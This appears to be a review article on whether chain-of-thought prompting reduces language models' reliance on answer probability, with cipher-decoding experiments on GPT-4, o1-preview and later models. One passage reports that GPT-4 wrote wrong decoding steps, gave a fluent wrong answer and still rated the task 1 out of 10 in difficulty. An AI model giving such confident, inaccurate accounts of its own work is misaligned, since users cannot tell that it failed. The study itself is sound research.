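# How Chain-of-Thought Prompting Changes a Language Model's Reliance on Answer Probability

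## Answer probability, step-by-step prompting and how dependence is measured

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting means asking the model to write intermediate steps before it answers, which makes its answers more accurate on many tasks. Since 2023, researchers have documented that models answer more accurately when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where that likelihood has no bearing on what is correct. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to put reversed lists of words back in order. It succeeded 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% of the time when the result was an improbable jumble, although the procedure is the same for both. A model that writes out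 each step of the procedure should have less need to guess, so CoT should narrow this gap. Whether it does varies by task and depends partly on how researchers measure the gap.

### From next-word prediction to reasoning models

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of that work, describes how a language model is trained. The model starts with random numerical parameters. Developers show it many passages of text, mostly from the Internet, and at each position it assigns probabilities to the possible next words. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the word that came next more probable in future. After "I wrote a", a trained model should give "letter" or "book" a high probability and "waffle" a low one. This phase is called pretraining. Shorter phases follow, such as instruction tuning,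 which fits the model's behavior to what people want from it. To produce text, the model picks a token from its probability distribution, adds it to the input and repeats.

Internet text contains sums, summaries, translations and puzzles, so a model that gets good at predicting it picks up many skills. All of these skills depend on estimates of what text is likely to come next.

Direct prompting asks for the answer with no written steps. For example, a shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet. Rot-13, which moves them 13 places, turns "stay" into "fgnl". Under direct prompting, the model must decode "fgnl" to "stay" at once. Under chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, it first writes that f becomes s, g becomes t, n becomes a and l becomes y, then gives the word. A CoT prompt may include a worked example of such steps or just ask for them.

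A reasoning model writes steps without being told to. An early example was OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make o1 solve problems through a chain of thought. Users could see the answer and the length of the chain, but not the chain itself. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) defines reasoning models in much the same way, with DeepSeek-R1 as its example, and describes chains that include hypotheses, revisions and checks as well as calculations. Much of the evidence on answer probability comes from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of 2023 and 2024 that did not have this training.

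### Why a likely answer has an advantage

McCoy and colleagues start from what next-word prediction requires. Given an input, the model should find the output that maximizes P(output | input). By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input).

The denominator is the same for every candidate output, so candidates can be compared by the product of the other two terms. The likelihood, P(input | output), measures how well a candidate fits the input. The prior, P(output), is the tendency to produce that output regardless of the input.

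The prior matters for an open-ended request because many outputs fit. A cipher is deterministic, so exactly one word fits the input and every other word has a likelihood of zero. Zero multiplied by any prior is still zero, so in principle the prior is irrelevant. But a neural network that has learned from examples will rarely have learned the likelihood perfectly. It will give wrong candidates a small likelihood, so the prior can affect its answer.

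Their claim is about the problem the model has to solve. It predicts that the model will behave like a system that multiplies a likelihood by a prior, but it doesn't describe the mechanism, and they do not claim that the model computes and multiplies the two. Cognitive scientists call this a "computational-level" analysis, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents the claim as one.

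An example with invented numbers shows how large an effect a small error in the likelihood can have. The correct decoding is the nonsense word STAZ and the rival is STAY, both taken from *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024). Suppose the priors are 10⁻⁷ for STAZ and 10⁻⁴ for STAY.

| | Prior | Likelihood, poorly learned | Product | Likelihood, well learned | Product |
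|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAZ (correct) | 10⁻⁷ | 0.9 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.9 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| STAY (rival) | 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |

STAY has a prior advantage of 1,000 to 1, so the correct answer, STAZ, wins only if the input favors it by more than that. With the poorly learned likelihood, the input favors STAZ by only 90 to 1, so STAY wins by about 11 to 1. If STAY's likelihood falls to 10⁻⁵ and the priors are unchanged, STAZ wins by 90 to 1.

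If STAY is instead the correct answer and STAZ the rival, and the likelihood is still poorly learned, the odds favor STAY by 90,000 to 1. Probability sensitivity is this difference in accuracy, where a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gets the common word right and the rare word wrong.

Output probability is distinct from task frequency, which is how often a task or a variant of it appears in training text. The 2023 experiments tested both by asking GPT-4 to form acronyms from seven words. Output probability affected accuracy when GPT-4 joined the first letters. It was correct 76% of the time when the acronym was a common word such as STOPPED, and 67% of the time when it was a rare one such as GAMELIN. Task frequency had a far larger effect in this test, as accuracy fell to 3% when GPT-4 had to join the second letters, which people seldom do, to form the same target words.

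In the Bayesian account, output probability acts through the prior and task frequency acts through the likelihood. A rare task gives the model few examples to learn from, so the likelihood it learns is noisy and it relies more on its prior. In the extreme case, the likelihood is nearly flat and the model in effect samples from its prior. McCoy and colleagues report that on one rarely used cipher, GPT-4 returned the start of Hamlet's soliloquy instead of a sentence about a university professor. A method that helps with rare tasks may therefore reduce sensitivity to output probability as a side effect. An experiment has to vary output probability and task frequency separately to tell which one's effect has changed.

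### What written steps could change

With written steps the probability of an answer becomes a sum over all the chains the model might write:

P(answer | question) = Σ over chains of P(chain | question) × P(answer | chain, question).

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) base a training method on this sum in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, and point out that it differs from the probability of the same answer when the model does no thinking first. The two values need not be equal. In an ordinary run the model writes one chain, so its answer reflects only one sample from the chains that the sum covers.

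Writing out steps may help by sharpening the likelihood. The model may hardly have learned to decode a whole word at once, but decoding one letter is a small operation. Once the model has written "z" as the fourth letter, the last step is close to copying, and STAY contradicts the line above it. In the table, this lowers STAY's likelihood from 0.01 to 10⁻⁵. Writing the letters down does seem to matter. When Prabhakar and colleagues had GPT-4 go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter, accuracy was about the same as with direct prompting.

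The prior can still influence the output at three points, though. First, it can affect each step, because the model also writes the chain by next-token prediction, and after s, t and a, the letter y is a likelier continuation than z. Second, it may affect which chain the model uses. In their study of o1, McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model choosing among several lines of reasoning might favor those that end in a plausible-looking answer, but this is conjecture, since they could not see o1's chains. Third, it can affect the final answer, so that a model writes S, T, A, Z and then answers STAY. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) report that Llama 3 8B, a small open model, correctly spelled out "infidel" in its steps but answered "infield".

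The last route can produce a gap on its own. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model's steps are right 80% of the time for both words and that its wrong chains always spell the other word. It copies STAY faithfully but turns STAZ into STAY in 15% of cases. When STAZ is correct, the model answers correctly 0.8 × 0.85 = 68% of the time. When STAY is correct, it answers correctly 83% of the time: 80% from correct chains, plus 0.2 × 0.15 = 3% from wrong chains whose STAZ is miscopied as STAY. The final answers therefore differ in accuracy by 15 points between the two words, even though the steps are equally accurate for both. An earlier training method, in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023), treats P(answer | chain, question) as a fixed function that the model's parameters do not affect. This simplifies the derivation but excludes this route by assumption.

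There is also a theory of why steps should help in the first place. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, propose that steps link facts which training text seldom puts side by side. Pages about France name its capital, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages about France describe the climate of the capital. A model asked for that climate does better if it first writes "Paris". If A is the known fact, C the unknown and B the link, and if A tells one nothing more about C once B is known, then

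P(C | A) = Σ over B of P(C | B) × P(B | A).

Both factors on the right are common in the training text even where the pair on the left is rare.

To test this, they trained small transformers from scratch on artificial data from networks of 100 variables that influence one another. Each training sample showed only part of the network. They kept some pairs of variables from ever appearing together and then asked the models for the probability of one given the other. If the samples had shown neighborhoods of variables that really influence each other, the models estimated these probabilities better after generating the variables in between. They call this difference a "reasoning gap". It did not appear when the steps went through irrelevant variables or when the samples had shown nearly the whole network. It also did not appear when the neighborhoods did not match the real influences, because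 the models then had no reliable links to chain.

The models' failures are directly relevant to answer probability. The worse their estimates matched the true conditional probabilities, the closer they came to the target's marginal probability, or prior, which is how common its value is regardless of the evidence. The paper's theorem does not explain this fallback, since it predicts a uniform guess, and the authors leave the question open.

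Small networks of binary variables are very different from English, but a later experiment on full-size models gave a similar result. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), four models, including GPT-4o, learned artificial facts through fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) and could recall each one perfectly. On questions that required combining two separately learned facts, they reached good accuracy with written steps but stayed at chance without them. On this account, written steps should reduce a model's reliance on the prior when each link is familiar but the combination is not. There is no reason to expect much reduction when the model doesn't know the links reliably or already knows the direct connection well.

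### Measuring the dependence

Measuring how much a model depends on output probability first requires an estimate of that probability. McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, made less likely versions by substituting odd words that kept the sentences grammatical, and then shuffled the words of those versions to make very unlikely ones. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" becomes "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They used GPT-2, an older model, to estimate the probability of each set. For single words, Prabhakar and colleagues used the probability GPT-2 gives the word inside a fixed carrier sentence. For numbers, the estimate can be a count of occurrences in a large web corpus.

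These are all estimates of how likely the text is in general, which may differ from the prior of the model under test. Zhang and colleagues measured that prior more directly by asking Llama 3 to guess the answer before it had seen the encoded text. They then compared the ranking of candidate words in this blind guess with the ranking at each layer of the network as it worked on the real problem. Most layers tracked the blind guess either on every question or on none.

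The simplest measure of sensitivity is the gap in accuracy between questions with high-probability and low-probability answers. For GPT-4 on reversed lists, it is 97 − 53 = 44 percentage points. However, gaps compress near the ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 60% accuracy removes one in five errors, while going from 89% to 99% removes ten of every eleven, yet both are gaps of ten points. The odds ratio corrects for this. It is the odds of success (successes divided by failures) on questions with high-probability answers, divided by the odds on questions with low-probability answers. The ratio is 1.5 for 60% against 50%, about 12 for 99% against 89%, and about 29 for the reversed lists.

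A gap between two groups can also come from something else that differs between them. Logistic regression deals with this by predicting the log odds of a correct answer from several variables at once. For single-word ciphers Prabhakar and colleagues fitted

correct ~ log-probability of input + log-probability of output + frequency of the shift + size of the shift + min(shift, 26 − shift).

The last term is the smallest number of places the model must move each letter, since a shift of 25 backward is the same as a shift of 1 forward. The coefficient on output log-probability estimates the effect of answer probability among questions that match on the other variables, and raising *e* to that coefficient gives an odds ratio per unit of log-probability. The method fails when two variables are closely correlated. In a task that required swapping "a", "an" and "the" with the word before, input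 and output shared so many words that McCoy and colleagues could not trust a regression containing both, and needed further experiments to attribute the effect to the output. A tiny p-value also doesn't imply a large effect. The nine-point acronym gap in GPT-4 had p < 10⁻⁹ because there were many test items.

When output probability varies continuously, a rank correlation is a natural choice. Spearman's coefficient measures whether accuracy rises with frequency, whatever the shape of the curve. It is most useful for comparing rival explanations. When GPT-4 counted words, its accuracy correlated at 0.84 with how common the correct number is in text and at 0.70 with how large the number is, so size alone explains accuracy less well than frequency does.

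All these measures fail when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. Gemini 1.0 scored 0% on cipher sentences of every probability level in the experiments of McCoy and colleagues, so it could not do worse on unlikely answers. Accuracy near 100% is the bigger problem for recent models, which get most simple tasks right, and similar scores at that level are weak evidence that the dependence has gone. McCoy and colleagues dealt with this in two ways in their study of o1, both when measuring the effect of task frequency. One was to use harder items. o1 sorted words about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but when every word started with the letter i, it did substantially better on alphabetical order, the more common task. The other was to count the tokens in the hidden chain of thought. o1 formed first-letter acronyms with 100% accuracy and second-letter ones with 99.9%,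 but used far more tokens on the second-letter ones.

A rise in accuracy is weaker evidence still. Three invented results for CoT prompting, each a large improvement on the same direct-prompting baseline, show why:

| | High-probability answers | Low-probability answers | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 60% | 20% | 40 points | 6.0 |
| CoT, result A | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 9.0 |
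| CoT, result B | 95% | 70% | 25 points | 8.1 |
| CoT, result C | 85% | 82% | 3 points | 1.2 |

In A, the steps help both kinds of question by the same number of percentage points, and the dependence stays the same or grows. In B, the two measures move in opposite directions, with the gap narrowing while the odds ratio grows. In C, the dependence falls on both measures.

The Bayesian picture suggests how to interpret a case like B. Suppose a model chooses between two candidates in proportion to their products in the STAY/STAZ table, where the likelihood favors the correct word by L to 1 and the prior favors the common word by R to 1. The odds of success are L × R when the common word is correct and L / R when the rare one is, so the odds ratio is R² regardless of L. Better evidence can therefore shrink the accuracy gap in percentage points to almost nothing without changing the prior's influence.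 The gap in points is a reasonable measure for someone who only needs correct answers, but the odds ratio or the regression coefficient is a better guide to whether steps have changed the model's reliance on the prior. Average accuracy alone cannot settle that question.

The pattern of a model's errors can reveal more about its reliance on prior knowledge than any single accuracy figure. Zhang and colleagues raised Llama 3's accuracy at counting letters from 11.5% to 49.2% by adding an instruction not to rely on prior knowledge, which suggests the model had information that its prior was overriding. The same instruction raised accuracy on the cipher task only from 31.9% to 34.5%. Fine-tuning a single layer raised counting accuracy to 72.3% on numbers that had never been answers in the training set. After fine-tuning, accuracy no longer spiked at multiples of ten and instead fell as the lists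 got longer, as one would expect of a system that was counting and sometimes made mistakes.

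## Decoding ciphered sentences: direct answers, prompted steps and o1

Shift ciphers suit this question because a solver can decode each letter without looking at the rest of the sentence, so the sentence's probability has no bearing on the correct answer. The procedure is also easy to write out in steps. In 2023 McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ciphered sentences of high, medium and low probability, first with direct prompting and then with two kinds of prompted steps. In 2024 they tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It was far more accurate than GPT-4, but the measured gap in accuracy between probable and improbable sentences was at least as large.

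### Sentences matched on everything but probability

The test depends on how well the three sets of sentences match. The high-probability set came from 50 recent articles on Global Voices, an online news service. McCoy and colleagues used GPT-2 to find the most surprising token in each sentence, and kept 100 sentences in which even that token was fairly predictable. For the medium set, they used another language model, RoBERTa, to replace tokens one at a time. Each replacement had to have the same number of characters as the original and be an unlikely candidate, inside the top 95% of RoBERTa's probability mass but outside the top 90%. They generated about 20 versions of each sentence and picked the least likely one that was still grammatical. The low-probability set has the same words in shuffled order, with the first and last left in place.

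All three sets average 98.7 characters and 19.7 tokens. Their average log-probabilities under GPT-2 are −58.4, −86.3 and −144.5. Assuming these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a token in a shuffled sentence is on average about 80 times less likely than one in an original sentence. The enciphered versions have nearly the same log-probabilities (−302.6 to −306.9), because rot-13 turns all of them into gibberish. A difference in accuracy is therefore unlikely to come from sentence length or the appearance of the input.

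The direct prompt contained an explanation of rot-13, the example "Stay here!" with its encoding "Fgnl urer!", and a request to decode a new message. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the original sentence exactly. GPT-4 got 51% of the high-probability sentences right and 13% of the low-probability ones. In a regression that controlled for length and input probability, output probability had a significant effect for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

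Exact matching turns small differences in the error rate per token into large differences in sentence accuracy. If errors occurred independently and at a constant rate, 51% accuracy would mean an error in about 3.4% of tokens, and 13% would mean an error in about 9.8%. Real errors are not independent, but the calculation suggests that GPT-4 decoded most of the words even in shuffled sentences.

Three other tasks showed the same pattern in GPT-4, with sentences made in the same way:

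| Task | High-probability answers | Low-probability answers | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% | 38 points | 7 |
| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% | 44 points | 29 |
| Turning Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% | 55 points | 13 |
| Swapping articles with the word before | 83% | 2% | 81 points | about 240 |

Pig Latin moves the first consonants of each word to the end and adds "-ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". The odds ratio for article swapping is based on only two correct answers out of 100, so its exact size means little. In one failure on that task, the correct output was "Hal more the he props the and across distributed takes park in." GPT-4 wrote "Hal takes the more props and distributed them across the park in", which is closer to English but doesn't follow the instruction.

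Regression could not separate the effects of input and output probability on this task, so McCoy and colleagues tested four versions of it on the ordinary news sentences. GPT-4 had to swap each article with the word before or after it, and the resulting sentence was either grammatical or ungrammatical. When swapping with the word before, GPT-4 scored 83% if the output was grammatical and 5% if it was not. When swapping with the word after, it scored 62% and 57%. They concluded that the output matters most because it accounts for the largest difference. That is reasonable, but the small gap between the second pair of scores suggests that the effect depends a good deal on the details of the task.

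### Errors that lead to likelier text

An accuracy gap has at least two possible explanations. Improbable sentences might just be harder to decode, which could produce errors of any kind, or the model might replace the right answer with more likely text, which should produce predictable errors. To tell these apart, McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a grammatical but unlikely word, at most two single-character edits away. For example, they changed the ending of one sentence from "a bridge of their own" to "a bridge of their owl".

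Both models gave the more likely original word more often than the word in the cipher. GPT-4 turned "owl" into "own", "otters" into "others", "chanted" into "changed" and "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility". In rot-13, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja", so "own" doesn't match the last letter of the input. GPT-4 sometimes decoded unlikely wording correctly, as with "our mail challenge", though it made a mistake elsewhere in that sentence.

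This is better evidence for the influence of the prior than the accuracy gap is. Random errors would have produced many different neighboring strings, but these errors produced a word that the experimenters had named in advance. The tendency can also be useful, since it corrects typing errors. McCoy and colleagues expect that people would make similar corrections, because readers in earlier experiments often reinterpreted implausible sentences as plausible ones.

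GPT-4 did much worse on rare shifts. With direct prompting and ordinary sentences, it scored 82% on rot-1, 76% on rot-3 and at least 50% on rot-13, but under 3% on every other shift. Those three are the most common shifts in C4, a large corpus of web text. Rot-3 is common because Julius Caesar used it, and rot-13 because online forums use it to hide spoilers. The size of the shift cannot explain the scores, since GPT-4 got only 2% on rot-2.

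GPT-4's rot-13 answers were on average 3.4 edits away from the correct text. Its rot-10 answers were on average 68.4 edits away, on sentences of about 99 characters, so they had little to do with the input. Prior probability almost entirely determined these answers, and many were well-known lines. Besides the soliloquy from Hamlet, GPT-4 returned a motivational saying that begins "We are what we repeatedly do" and a version of the sentence about the quick brown fox.

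A prior that ignores the prompt doesn't explain some errors. One rot-2 sentence was about a decision and the political climate of the time. GPT-4 decoded it as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time." "Decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision", but the instructions had just mentioned ciphers and decoding. A wrong answer can therefore displace the right one because it is likely after those instructions, even if it is unlikely in general. GPT-2's score for an isolated sentence misses this effect, so it only approximates how strongly other answers compete with the correct one.

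### Three ways of prompting

McCoy and colleagues then compared three prompts on shift ciphers. The first was the direct prompt, and the second added the instruction "Make sure to think step by step" and a request for the decoded message on the last line. The third was a CoT prompt with a worked example showing "Fgnl urer!" decoded in a numbered list, one character per line, followed by the full phrase.

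The researchers chose the worked example after informally trying several formats, including one that went word by word. They had expected the best results from shifting the whole sentence back one place in the alphabet at a time until it was decoded, but listing the letters individually worked better. The comparison was therefore a fair test of written steps.

The step-by-step prompt and the worked example both raised decoding accuracy substantially, but accuracy was still higher for probable sentences. In GPT-4, output log-probability had a significant effect with all three prompts (p < 10⁻⁷ for the direct and step-by-step prompts, p < 10⁻⁸ for the worked example). These p-values don't show whether the steps made the effect weaker or stronger.

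The effect of task frequency changed more. Accuracy still spiked at rot-13, and it was still higher for rot-1 and rot-3 than for rot-2. But the difference between rot-13 and rot-2 in decoding became less clear as the steps became more explicit, with p < 10⁻⁷ for direct prompting, p < 10⁻⁴ for the step-by-step prompt and p = 0.22 for the worked example. The last value suggests that letter-by-letter steps removed much of rot-2's disadvantage, though it doesn't establish that the two shifts had become equally easy. With the same steps, accuracy was still significantly lower for rot-12 than for rot-13 (p < 10⁻⁴). Shifting a letter by 2 takes much less counting than shifting it by 12, so written steps may help most when each one is easy. Prabhakar and colleagues later tested this idea on single words.

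Prompted steps appeared to lower GPT-4's accuracy at encoding English into rot-13, the opposite of their effect on decoding. With the direct prompt, GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of high-probability sentences and 11% of low-probability ones. McCoy and colleagues offer no explanation for the drop with prompted steps. Direct encoding may draw on enciphered forms of common words that appeared in the model's training data, such as "gur" for "the", and working letter by letter may lose this help. The model must also join the letters into strings that don't look like English words, so the prior doesn't help at the last step.

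Writing out the individual letters seems to matter more than writing something that looks like reasoning. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives examples from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In one, GPT-4o listed every letter mapping for a shift of 6 and decoded the message correctly. In the matching encoding task, it listed no mappings and got the answer wrong. In another example, it had to decode the nonsense string "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. It described the method correctly but wrote no letters down, and answered "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe". It had decoded the second word correctly but replaced the first with an English word. These are single responses, but the last one is the same kind of error as "owl" and "own", made by a newer model that had stated the procedure correctly.

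GPT-4 can also write out steps that are wrong. In September 2023 McCoy and colleagues asked its online chat version to decode a rot-10 sentence whose first word was "Those". GPT-4 wrote out the first five letters as A, i, m, w and e, of which only the last is right. It then gave a fluent sentence beginning with "After", which matches neither the correct decoding nor the letters it had written out. When they asked how difficult the question had been, GPT-4 rated it 1 out of 10. It gave the same rating after all 15 wrong answers they asked about, five on this cipher and ten on counting and article swapping. Neither the fluent answer nor the rating would have shown a user that the decoding had failed.

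### o1-preview on the same tasks

Unlike GPT-4, o1 was trained to reason, which might have weakened tendencies that come from next-word prediction. McCoy and colleagues tested o1-preview on decoding ciphers, decoding Pig Latin, swapping articles and reversing lists of words. They left out the tasks with large datasets because o1 was expensive to run.

Accuracy rose with output probability on all four tasks. On ciphers it ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. For the datasets, McCoy and colleagues refer to their 2023 paper, and they plot GPT-4's earlier results alongside those of o1. They do not state which shift produced the 47% and 92%. GPT-4's figures come from rot-13, so it is very likely that o1's do too, and the two models can then go side by side:

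| | High-probability answers | Low-probability answers | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct prompting | 51% | 13% | 38 points | 7 |
| o1-preview | 92% | 47% | 45 points | 13 |

o1-preview was much more accurate on both kinds of sentence. It did about as well on shuffled sentences as GPT-4 had done on ordinary ones. But its probability sensitivity was no smaller by either measure. The rough conversion to errors per token gives a similar picture. GPT-4's error rate is about three times as high on shuffled sentences as on ordinary ones (9.8% against 3.4%), and o1-preview's is about nine times as high (3.8% against 0.4%).

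These results don't establish that o1's training increased the dependence. With 100 sentences in each condition, the seven-point difference between the two gaps has a standard error of about eight points. A 95% interval for the ratio of the two odds ratios runs from about 0.6 to 5.5. The data are therefore consistent with a moderate decrease, no change or a large increase, but they are evidence against o1's training having removed most of the dependence. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of written steps, because o1-preview and GPT-4 differ in their training as well as in whether they write a chain of thought.

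On all four tasks, o1 also tended to use more tokens in its hidden chain when the answer was improbable. For ciphers and word reversal, the three sets of sentences have the same average length, so the extra tokens did not come from longer messages. McCoy and colleagues take them as a sign of greater difficulty. Alternatively, o1 may have decoded a shuffled sentence, got a result that looked wrong, and gone over it again. Because the chains were hidden, we can't tell from the token counts whether the first attempt was harder or o1 made a second check. In either case, the probability of the answer affected how much work o1 did on a task where it should not matter.

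Task frequency had a much smaller effect on o1 than on earlier models. GPT-4 scored 39% when it turned English into Pig Latin, but 13% with "Boar Etruscan", an invented variant that adds "-uv" instead of "-ay". It sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order but only 32% in reverse. o1 got similar scores on the common and rare variants of all five task types in this comparison. This is an improvement, but many of o1's scores were close to 100%, where a difference is hard to detect.

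A gap returned when the items became harder, as with the lists of words that all start with *i*. The cipher tests are more informative because they vary both the cipher and the probability of the sentence. On high-probability sentences, o1 did about equally well with rot-13 and rot-12, but on medium- and low-probability sentences it did better with rot-13. The Bayesian account predicts this pattern. If o1 had learned rot-12 less well, it would still decode likely sentences correctly, because the prior favors them and makes up for the weaker evidence. Unlikely sentences get no such help, so the weakness would show up on them but not in a test that used only ordinary sentences.

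o1 also used far more tokens on rot-12 than on rot-13, even where its accuracy was nearly identical. Second-letter acronyms showed the same increase. But token use was almost the same for the common and rare variants of the other three tasks (sorting, Pig Latin and a linear function), so rarity does not always lead to a longer chain.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the prior could affect o1. It could influence each step o1 writes, since o1 probably had a great deal of training in next-word prediction before its reasoning training, or it could influence how o1 chooses among several lines of reasoning. Both could happen together, and accuracy scores and token counts cannot distinguish them. As one remedy, they propose giving part of the work to a component that is not probabilistic, such as a module that runs Python code. A short program decodes "owl" as easily as "own", although the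 model would still have to write the program and copy its output correctly.

### Familiar quotations and invented records

o1-preview is now an old model, and its 47% should not stand for what current reasoning models can do. Some evidence on other reasoning models comes from a benchmark of early 2025. Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, encrypted 262 invented texts with nine ciphers, which gave 2,358 problems. The texts imitate private records such as passport details, police reports and bank transactions. Each prompt gave three examples of plain and encrypted text, told the model to think step by step, and asked it to decrypt a new message. In the main test the model had to work out the rule from the examples.

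In an additional experiment, Li and colleagues compared private records with familiar literary text, such as quotations from Shakespeare. Every model they tested did better on the literary text. The scores below are averages over the nine ciphers:

| | Familiar literary text | Invented private records | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning models** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.6% | 29.4% | 17 points | 2.1 |
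| o1-mini | 44.0% | 29.0% | 15 points | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 27.5% | 15.5% | 12 points | 2.1 |
| **Chat models** | | | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.1% | 49.3% | 20 points | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 30.9% | 10.6% | 20 points | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.5% | 12.5% | 17 points | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.0% | 14.5% | 14 points | 2.4 |

The odds ratios are somewhat lower for the reasoning models, at about 2, than for the chat models, at 2.3 to 3.8. This could mean that reasoning training reduces the dependence a little, but the evidence is weak. Most of the scores for individual ciphers are multiples of 1/23, which implies only about 23 texts of each kind. The averages also include ciphers that almost no model could solve, such as the Vigenère cipher, which uses a keyword to vary the shift between letters. Scores near zero on both kinds of text reduce the average gap. Because the prompt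 asked every model to think step by step, the table does not compare written steps with direct answers.

The gaps are larger on rot-13 alone, the closest match to the earlier experiments. DeepSeek-R1 scored 85% on literary text and 58% on private records, o1-mini 83% and 61%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 87% and 39%. For o1-mini, about two thirds of the overall gap came from two ciphers that rearrange letters instead of replacing them. On the cipher that reverses the whole text, o1-mini recovered 61% of the literary texts but only 9% of the records.

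However, the two kinds of text differ in more than probability. The records contain many names, dates, identification numbers and unusual punctuation marks, and the model may have memorized a famous quotation. The 2023 sentence sets are a much better test of output probability itself because they were matched on length and built from the same material.

The 2023 experiments also differ in that the prompt named the cipher, so the plausibility of the decoded text was irrelevant. In *CipherBank*, the model has to find the rule, and readable English is reasonable evidence that it has done so. Some of the advantage of familiar text could therefore come from sensible use of the prior. Finding the rule is a large part of the difficulty for some models. When Li and colleagues described the algorithm in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's score on the main benchmark rose from 25.9% to 57.7%. They did not repeat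 the comparison of literary text and private records with that prompt, so we don't know how much of the gap remains once the model knows the rule.

A second experiment comes closer to changing the probability of a given text. Li and colleagues took the 40 records that were most predictable to a Llama model and added noise to them. For example, "Card Number" became "Card Numbr", and the last digit of the number became a word. Over six ciphers, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 38.5% to 10.4%, o1-mini's from 24.3% to 5.8%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's from 22.9% to 9.3%. The chat models' scores also fell steeply, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropping from 59.2% to 25.1%. But some of the noisy versions are longer and contain more symbols, and most models also did worse on longer texts, so improbable wording is probably not the only cause.

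The wrong answers support the idea that likely text was displacing the right answer. In one record, a model kept an officer's name, John, and his number, but changed him from a sergeant in the homicide department to a manager in the finance department. In another, the last of a student's courses changed from biochemistry to bioinformatics. Li and colleagues call this shortcut reasoning, in which a model decrypts part of the text and fills in the rest from context. They also found many errors in names, which are hard to predict from context. Names accounted for 49% of o1's errors on Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet so that A becomes Z.

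Models can also have a prior over the rule itself. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random letters are no evidence for any shift, so a model without preferences would spread its probability evenly over the 26 options, including a shift of zero. All three models had clear preferences. Gemma 3 4B concentrated on a single shift, possibly because Caesar's cipher uses a shift of 3, while Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts. In a task like *CipherBank*, such a preference could lead a model to favor the wrong rule before it has decoded any text. Cheng and colleagues did not ask the models for written steps, so their results don't show whether steps would correct this.

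Current reasoning models are much stronger than o1-preview and may decode nearly all of the 2023 sentences correctly, which would hide any remaining dependence on answer probability. A more informative test would use longer messages or rarer shifts, state the rule in the prompt, and record the number of reasoning tokens as well as accuracy. It would also include the altered sentences, because even a few errors can reveal a preference for probable words if they repeatedly change "owl" to "own".

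## Decoding single words: answer probability, memorization and noisy steps

The sentence experiments of 2023 suggested that writing out steps helps most when each step is easy. In 2024, Prabhakar and colleagues followed up with single words and all 25 shift ciphers. They varied the answer's probability separately from the cipher, and compared ciphers that differ in how common they are online and how far each letter has to move. All three factors affected GPT-4's accuracy when it wrote out its steps. On rot-13, it decoded 70% of the most probable words and 26% of the least probable.

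### Words of equal length and unequal probability

Every test word has seven letters and is exactly two tokens long for GPT-4. Prabhakar and colleagues made the words by joining three-letter tokens that can begin a word to four-letter tokens that can continue one, which produced both real words and nonsense. Without this control, improbable strings would usually split into more tokens than common words, and the extra tokens could lower accuracy on their own.

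They scored each word by the log-probability GPT-2 gives to the text *The word is "mariner"*, minus the log-probability of *The word is "* alone. The score includes the closing quotation mark because the mark shows that the word has ended. Without it, a string that often begins longer words would get too high a score.

They then chose five equally spaced points along the range of scores and collected a bin of 150 words for each. The top bin contains words such as "mariner", "shrines" and "paywall", and the bottom bin contains strings such as "xcbrouw", "jsxrouw" and "levjspx". They used 100 words from each bin to test the models and kept the other 50 to check a statistical model of the results. With 25 shifts, the 500 test words give 12,500 problems per prompt. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reused the top bin to test newer models and notes that it includes nonstandard forms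 such as "choosed".

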